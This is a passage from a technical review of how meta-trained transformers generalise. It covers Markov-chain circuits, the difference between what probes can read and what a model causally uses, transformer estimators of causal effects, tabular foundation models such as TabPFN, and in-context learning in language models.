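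The theorem covers test variances below $\gamma_1 + \gamma_2$, which is 2 in this example. The last column uses the same formula above that limit, where the step size is too large and each extra pass increases the error. Approximating gradient descent more closely therefore makes the model more general only for test variances below the limit.

The proof describes the weights with the lowest loss and assumes a restricted form for them. Xue and colleagues did not train this linear transformer, so they leave open whether gradient-based training would find these weights. Their experiments used other problems, including one in which a transformer with a single repeated layer had to follow a chain of four references through a sequence of symbols. The training and test sequences differed in whether the visited positions added up to an even or an odd number. Accuracy on sequences of the training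 kind was close to 100% after about 2 repetitions of the layer, while accuracy on the other kind kept rising until about 44 repetitions. This fits the theory's prediction but does not show that the network moved closer to any particular algorithm.

### Four strategies for Markov chains

Gibson and colleagues connect behaviour and internal computation more completely in their experiments with Markov chains. Their two-layer transformer reads a sequence of up to 256 states and predicts the next state at each step. They trained it on lists of 8 to 1,024 chains and compared it with the same four strategies that Park and colleagues used, two that generalise and two that memorise.

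For a chain with 10 states, the two generalising predictors are

$$\hat p(\tau) = \frac{n_\tau + 1}{n + 10}, \qquad \hat p(\tau \mid \mu) = \frac{m_{\tau\mu} + 1}{n_\mu + 10}.$$

The frequency rule on the left uses only how often state $\tau$ occurred among the $n$ states so far. The transition rule on the right uses how often $\tau$ followed the $n_\mu$ earlier occurrences of the current state $\mu$. Suppose $\tau$ makes up 25 of 256 states but followed 8 of the 20 earlier occurrences of $\mu$. The frequency rule then gives $\tau$ a probability of 26/266, or 0.10, and the transition rule gives 9/30, or 0.30.

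The two memorising predictors average the training chains' transition tables, weighted by posterior probability, just as the memorising predictor for regression averages its stored vectors. One computes the probabilities from state frequencies and the other from transitions. The transformer's predictions were close to those of one of the four predictors at almost every stage of training and for almost every list length.

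Gibson and colleagues then measured the share of the first layer's attention that goes to the previous state, and the share of the second layer's attention that goes to states that immediately followed earlier occurrences of the current one. They also computed the effective number of positions each layer attends to.

| Strategy | First layer attends to | Second layer attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Either strategy based on state frequencies | The whole sequence | Not a distinguishing feature |
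| Recalling a chain from transitions | The preceding state | The whole sequence |
| Estimating transitions from the context | The preceding state | States that followed the current one before |

The changes in attention coincided with the changes in behaviour, including the temporary general solution at intermediate list lengths. Attention alone did not distinguish the two frequency-based strategies, so Gibson and colleagues traced the connections between the network's parts. They replaced the vector passing along one connection with its average over many sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. The current state played essentially no role when the model generalised from frequencies, but when it recalled a chain from frequencies, it combined them with the current state to look up a stored table.

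The circuit that estimates transitions is a known pattern called an induction head. The first layer records at each position which state came before it. The second layer finds the positions whose preceding state matches the current state and averages the states at those positions, which amounts to counting transitions. This procedure does not depend on the list of training chains.

The circuit that recalls chains instead converts each pair of neighbouring states into a vector and averages these vectors over the sequence. Gibson and colleagues call this average a task vector. It identifies the training chain, and a later feed-forward network combines it with the current state to make a prediction. When the researchers inserted the task vector from one chain's sequence while the model was reading a sequence from another chain, the model predicted according to the first chain's transition table,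 so it does use this vector.

The traced circuit does not fully explain recall. With 64 or 128 training chains, it performed poorly when the experimenters disabled all other connections, although swapping task vectors still worked. Knowing the type of circuit is also not enough to tell whether a model memorises. In a stripped-down network with no induction head, the averaging circuit learned to recall chains from short lists but to estimate transitions from very long ones, provided the task vector had about 100 entries, one for each transition probability. An experimenter who found only the averaging circuit would still have to check what its task vector encodes.

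Gibson and colleagues also explain why training produces the induction head. They reduced the transformer to a model with eight trained numbers and a set of position preferences, in which two weak statistical regularities in the sequences move the attention weights toward the induction head from the start. One is that a chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it occupied two steps earlier. As their theory predicts, when they removed this regularity, attention to the preceding state initially grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it. This supports the claim about training much more strongly than a construction alone, although it depends on the reduced model and a simpler training method.

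### When a probe finds something the model does not use

The task-vector experiment was convincing because it changed the internal quantity and observed the effect. A probe only establishes that the information is present. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, show how misleading this can be. They trained transformers to find one digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$. For digit position $D$, counted from zero on the right, the answer is

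$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

The formula suggests computing $B^D$, dividing $N$ by it, rounding down and taking the remainder. The models answered 99.83% of held-out problems correctly. Linear probes at the token for $D$ recovered $B^D$ almost perfectly and explained 96% of the variance in the quotient $N/B^D$, so the models seemed to follow these steps.

Darade and Thorat then replaced what the output positions read from that token with the corresponding information from another problem. Changing $N$ or $B$ never changed the answer, though it should have if the output used the quotient stored there. When the other problem differed only in $D$, the models gave that problem's answer 99.84% of the time. The output read that token for which digit to report, not for the quotient. Probes could even recover much of the quotient from untrained networks with random weights.

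These transformers do not estimate anything from a context, but the same doubt applies to regression. Recovering the least squares weights from a layer does not show that the model's prediction depends on them. To test this, an experimenter could replace these weights in the layer with those from another context and check whether the predictions at several new inputs change to match the new weights.

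Probes can also miss information that a model uses. In transformers trained to count objects in images, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that some tokens in the middle layers influenced the answer although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the object tokens, but changing those tokens had no effect on the answer.

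Even a confirmed mechanism may stop working on unfamiliar tasks. Gibson and colleagues measured attention on sequences from the training chains, and their new chains came from the same random process as the training chains. Hill and colleagues' spectral signature responds to unfamiliar inputs but does not identify a rule. Experimenters therefore need to repeat internal measurements on shifted data. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) did so for models that predict closing brackets. Attention to the matching opening bracket, which the models need for their predictions, remained nearly perfect outside the training distribution. Probes for nesting depth and distance still ranked the cases roughly correctly there but predicted the actual values poorly.

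## Do models used on real data pass the same tests?

Developers also meta-train models on simulated datasets so that they can use the models on real ones, for example to estimate the effect of a medical treatment or to fill in a missing column of a table. Nobody knows the exact process that generated a real dataset or the lowest error achievable on it, so most tests on real data only compare a model with other methods. Even if the model clearly beats them, the comparison doesn't show which rule it has learned.

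### Causal effects

Patients who take a drug may recover more slowly because the drug harms them, or because doctors give it mainly to the sickest. In the second case, severity of illness is a confounder, a variable that influences both the treatment and the outcome. A regression can adjust for the confounder if the data include it. Otherwise, an analyst can look for an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only through the treatment and is independent of the confounder. Two-stage least squares uses the instrument to predict the treatment, then regresses the outcome on that prediction.

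Bynum, Puli and colleagues (2025), in *Black Box Causal Inference*, replace such methods with a transformer trained on simulated datasets whose true effects are known. In their main simulator, the confounder $x$, the instrument $u$ and the noise $e$ have standard normal distributions, and

$$t = \gamma_x x + \gamma_t u, \qquad y = \beta_x x + \beta_t t + \beta_y e.$$

For each task, the simulator draws new values of $\gamma_t$, $\beta_t$ and $\beta_y$ uniformly between −1 and 1, and gives $\gamma_x$ and $\beta_x$ a new random sign and a size between 1 and 2. The model must estimate the effect $\beta_t$. The table gives root mean squared errors on 1,000 new tasks from the same simulator. The last row follows from the range of $\beta_t$.

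| Data available | Method | 100 data points | 1,000 data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | Meta-trained transformer | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Confounder | Linear regression | 1.59 | 0.37 |
| Confounder | Neural network fitted to each dataset | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Instrument | Meta-trained transformer | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Instrument | Two-stage least squares, linear | 43.7 | 1.03 |
| Instrument | Two-stage least squares, neural network | 0.74 | 0.46 |
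| None | Always answering zero | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The transformer outperforms the other methods in every comparison, but with 100 data points all four per-dataset methods do worse than always estimating zero. A few nearly uninformative datasets can make the average errors this large. When $\gamma_t$ is close to zero, the treatment is almost an exact multiple of the confounder, and linear regression can barely separate their effects. With 100 points and $\beta_y = 0.5$, its standard error is 0.1 at $\gamma_t = 0.5$ but 5 at $\gamma_t = 0.01$. Two-stage least squares has the same weakness because it in effect divides by an estimate of $\gamma_t$. On such datasets, a Bayes estimator for this simulator would rely on its prior, which confines the effect to between −1 and 1.

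Other results in the paper fit this explanation. When the confounder and the instrument each had five components, the instrument's influence on the treatment was rarely close to zero. Linear regression then had an error of 0.133 with 100 points, almost as low as the transformer's 0.124. Bynum and colleagues also tested double machine learning, which uses separate regressions to remove the confounder's influence from the treatment and the outcome. With 100 points, its linear version had an error of 263, which fell to 0.30 after they discarded estimates outside −2 to 2, compared with 0.28 for the transformer. With 1,000 points, its error was 0.15 and the transformer's was 0.25. The ranking is uncertain, though, because another comparison gives the transformer's error in this setting as 0.12. When only the instrument was available, the transformer had the lower error at both sample sizes.

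A transformer could succeed on new tasks from this simulator by memorising its training tasks. Bynum, Ranganath and Cho (2026), in *Computational Identifiability*, repeated these problems with a fixed list of 10,000 training datasets. A task has only five coefficients, so 10,000 random tasks cover the space fairly densely. By a rough calculation, the nearest task on the list would have a $\beta_t$ off by about 0.1, which is no worse than the transformer's errors in the table.

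The 2025 paper includes one test on data that differed from the training data. A transformer trained on outcomes from random splines (curves made of polynomial pieces) still estimated effects well when random decision trees or small neural networks generated the outcomes. Regression transformers failed on new types of function, but average effects are easier to estimate because errors at individual points can cancel out. The researchers also kept the causal structure, the confounder's distribution and the treatment assignment the same as in training, and they rescaled the effects by the observed spread of outcomes.

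Bynum and colleagues tested a transformer on real outcomes, using data on a job-training programme that economists had also evaluated in a randomised trial. They trained it on the real participants' characteristics with simulated earnings, then gave it the real earnings. Of the methods that used non-randomised data, the transformer came closest to the trial's estimate, and its estimates varied less in small samples. This is encouraging, but it is only one programme, and a prior that happened to be concentrated near the true effect would also give accurate and stable estimates.

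### Finding a matching data point

*Computational Identifiability* examines whether a trained model can answer a causal question to within a chosen error, given a prior, a sample size and a type of network. In one experiment, the effect of treatment differs between individuals because of a variable missing from the data. The context contains 50 ordinary observations and, for each, a simulated twin with the opposite treatment and the same noise. If the model can find an individual's twin, it can calculate that individual's effect exactly from the difference between the two outcomes.

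With 100 data points and very noisy outcomes, a network with attention reached an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.89, while a network that averages its encodings of the data points reached 0.47. Attention can compare the query with every data point, but the averaging network computes its average before it processes the query, so it cannot pick out a single data point that matches. Both networks trained on the same kind of tasks, so a broad simulator is not enough if the architecture cannot learn the required operation.

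Bynum and colleagues also found that estimates of individual effects could be much worse with 1,000 data points than with 100. They trained a separate model for each size, so this result doesn't test whether a model generalises to larger samples than it was trained on. Finding one twin among 1,000 points may simply be harder to learn.

Their networks also estimate how likely an answer is to fall within the chosen error of the true value. These estimates matched the actual success rates on new tasks from the training simulator, but the experiments do not test them on tasks unlike those the simulator produces. On real data the true effect is usually unknown, so such an estimate might be a user's only warning that an answer is inaccurate.

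### Tables larger than those in training

Tabular prediction is the most developed use of meta-trained models. A tabular foundation model receives the labelled rows of a table as context and predicts the labels of new rows. Nagler's experiment used an early version of TabPFN, the best-known series. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the maximum number of supported rows rose from 1,000 in the first version to 10,000 in the second, 100,000 in version 2.5 and one million in versions 3 and 3.5. In *TabPFN-3* (2026), the limit depends on the number of columns, falling from one million rows with 200 columns to 1,000 rows with 20,000 columns.

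A model that can process a million rows may still predict poorly from them. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 models on 142 real datasets, including tuned decision-tree ensembles and neural networks. The tabular foundation models were competitive or better on datasets with up to 100,000 training rows. On the 22 larger datasets, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 fell far behind, although both could process them. Some of the researchers also develop TabPFN or TabICLv2, so the evaluation is not independent, but the result on the larger datasets is unfavorable to their own models.

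Nagler's theory predicts such a disadvantage, because in it the bias of a fixed transformer stops falling at some sample size. The results cannot confirm the theory, because the benchmark's large datasets differ from its small ones in more than size. Unlike the foundation models, the competitors also adjust their weights to each dataset. A better test would give one frozen model increasingly large samples of the same table and compare how much its error falls with how much a tuned competitor's error falls.

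Models can also make predictions outside the range of the rows in their context. In *Meta Models*, Li and Liu (2026) used TabPFN to predict the final loss of language-model training runs from records of earlier runs. In one collection, its mean absolute error was 0.0063 for model sizes within the range of the records and 0.0227 for larger models. XGBoost, a decision-tree method, had errors of 0.0103 and 0.0226, so TabPFN's advantage disappeared outside the range. In another collection, TabPFN remained clearly more accurate than XGBoost outside the range. In both cases, a fitted scaling law helped with extrapolation by predicting the overall trend, and TabPFN predicted only the deviations from it.

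### Tables unlike those in training

Many real predictions concern a group absent from the labelled rows, such as patients at a new hospital. *Beyond IID* analysed several dataset properties together and found that only two significantly worsened the best foundation model's rank: more than 100,000 rows, and test rows from new groups. Predicting later periods from earlier ones had no significant effect once the analysis accounted for dataset size. TabPFN-2.6 improved substantially when the researchers left the group column in its original form, so part of the difficulty with groups came from data preparation.

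Prior Labs responded by changing the simulator, which now generates some tables whose test rows come from a different group than the labelled rows. It also generates more wide tables and columns with many categories. TabPFN-3.5 ranked first overall on the same benchmark. Tuned neural networks still led on grouped, temporal and large datasets, but TabPFN-3.5 matched the best competitors on grouped and temporal datasets with up to 100,000 rows. For some grouped datasets, Prior Labs gave TabPFN the group identifier, which the benchmark's usual procedure removes.

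The improvement fits the view that a wider training task distribution produces a more general estimator. But the developers also doubled the model's width and changed how it encodes numbers, so the simulator may account for only part of the improvement. Isolating the simulator's effect requires keeping everything else fixed, as *Shaping the Prior* (2026) does with a small model.

One of the new encodings replaces each value with its rank among the labelled rows of its column, which gives the model some generality it does not have to learn. Multiplying a column by ten or taking its logarithm leaves the ranks unchanged. The model also receives standardised values, which multiplication does not change either. Unfamiliar input units should therefore cause far less trouble than they did for the regression transformers of Naim and colleagues, which received raw numbers.

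Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a real table is out-of-distribution for TabPFN, because its simulator is not public. Zhao, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior*, studied four other models whose simulators they could run or reconstruct. They described every dataset by 21 statistics, such as the skew of its columns and the strength of the relation between columns and labels. They counted a real dataset as covered if its statistics were close enough to those of at least one of 1,024 simulated datasets.

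TabICLv2's simulator covered 58% of the classification datasets in a standard benchmark, the highest share among the four models. That figure ranged from 37% to 84% as Zhao and colleagues varied the definition of "close". Models with better coverage tended to predict better, but TabICLv2 accounted for most of this pattern. Once the researchers subtracted each model's average coverage, the remaining differences did not consistently predict which model did best on a given dataset. Distance from the training tasks may still matter, because the 21 statistics leave out some properties of a dataset, such as the shape of the boundary between classes.

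*Real-TabPFN* (2025) gives more direct evidence that simulated tables leave something out. It continued training TabPFN's second version on real tables, and the resulting model beat the original on most test datasets.

### Broad prior or learned lookup?

A model for tabular prediction can perform well after training on just one real table. Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, trained 88 models, each on a single real table, and tested them on 107 other datasets. A model trained only on a table of US colleges performed nearly as well as a random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees. Training tables were no more useful for datasets from their own field than for those from other fields.

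One table can supply many tasks, because training picks a random column as the label and a random subset of the others as inputs. A table with 10 columns allows $10 \times 2^9 = 5{,}120$ such choices. When Shaheen and colleagues limited the number of choices to five, the models did barely better than chance on new datasets. With tens of thousands of choices, they did well, although the rows of the table were the same. Raventós and colleagues found that the number of tasks matters, and this result extends their finding to real data.

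Shaheen and colleagues argue that these models look up similar rows and combine their labels, and that a Bayesian prior cannot explain transfer between unrelated tables. To test this, they changed the attention layers so that each row's query and key were identical, which makes attention depend on the distance between rows. The change had almost no effect on models trained on 1,732 tables and greatly helped models trained on just one of the least useful tables. The result shows that comparing rows by distance is enough for good predictions. It does not rule out a broad prior, because some Bayes estimators, such as Gaussian process regression, also combine labels with weights based on similarity.

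*Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* (2026) tests the Bayesian explanation by calculating the same joint probability in two ways. The probability that a customer is a student and has defaulted equals the probability of being a student times the probability of default among students. It also equals the probability of default times the probability of being a student among those who defaulted. The tabular models tested gave different answers for the two calculations, so they cannot be exact Bayes estimators for a single distribution over whole tables, though they could still approximate one. Even an exact Bayes estimator could fail the test if the simulator treats the label column differently from the others, because swapping the two columns would then change the prior.

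### Language models

Language models learn to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. No one has a list of the tasks in that text or of how often each occurs, so researchers cannot cleanly separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution tests. A model may do well on a task that seems new because its training text contained a similar one.

de Wynter (2026), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, approached this problem with a large set of behavioural experiments that removed or accounted for memorisation, pretraining, shifts in distribution, and the style and wording of prompts. Learning from examples in the prompt proved effective, but it generalised to unseen tasks only to a limited extent. As the number of examples grew, accuracy depended little on the choice of model, the style of the prompt or the distribution of the examples. Yet the models relied on regularities in the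 prompt, which made them sensitive to shifts in distribution, especially with chain-of-thought prompts, which ask for intermediate steps. Accuracy also differed between tasks with similar formal structure. A general procedure for such tasks should treat them alike, so this is evidence against one.

In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested the behaviour and analysed the internal activations of Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes. Pythia includes checkpoints saved throughout training, so they could follow how in-context learning develops. They conclude that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but is not an independent symbolic algorithm, meaning one that applies formal rules regardless of content.

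Both studies thus conclude that the models neither purely memorise nor learn a fully general algorithm. They differ on how much the model matters. De Wynter finds that differences between models shrink with enough examples, and attributes the models' limits to the way they encode a problem as a sequence of words to continue. Niu and colleagues emphasise the model's capabilities and the course of its training, which suggests that better training could extend what it learns from a prompt. The findings may be compatible, since a model's training could matter most when examples are few. Pythia dates from 2023 and is far weaker than current models, which need not share its shortcomings.

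### Which synthetic results carry over?

The argument about training loss applies to every model meta-trained on simulated tasks, so accuracy on tasks the simulator never produces needs a separate test. Results about memorisation apply only where training reuses tasks, as with the fixed lists of causal datasets and the single tables of Shaheen and colleagues. They don't apply to a simulator that produces a new table every time.

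The numerical thresholds from the regression experiments do not apply to real tables. The number of tasks needed for ridge-like predictions already varied widely between those experiments, and real tables differ from one another in many more ways than regression vectors do. Real tables also have no counterpart to ridge regression that gives the best possible answer.

Developers can still run the synthetic tests on a finished tabular model, because it also accepts simulated tables. They could give it linear data with known noise and compare its predictions with those of ridge regression, then enlarge the sample or rescale the labels. For language models, even the argument about training loss is hard to apply, because nobody can list the tasks that training left out. Researchers can still reuse the design of the tests, such as the random relabelling that Singh and colleagues used to rule out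 recall.
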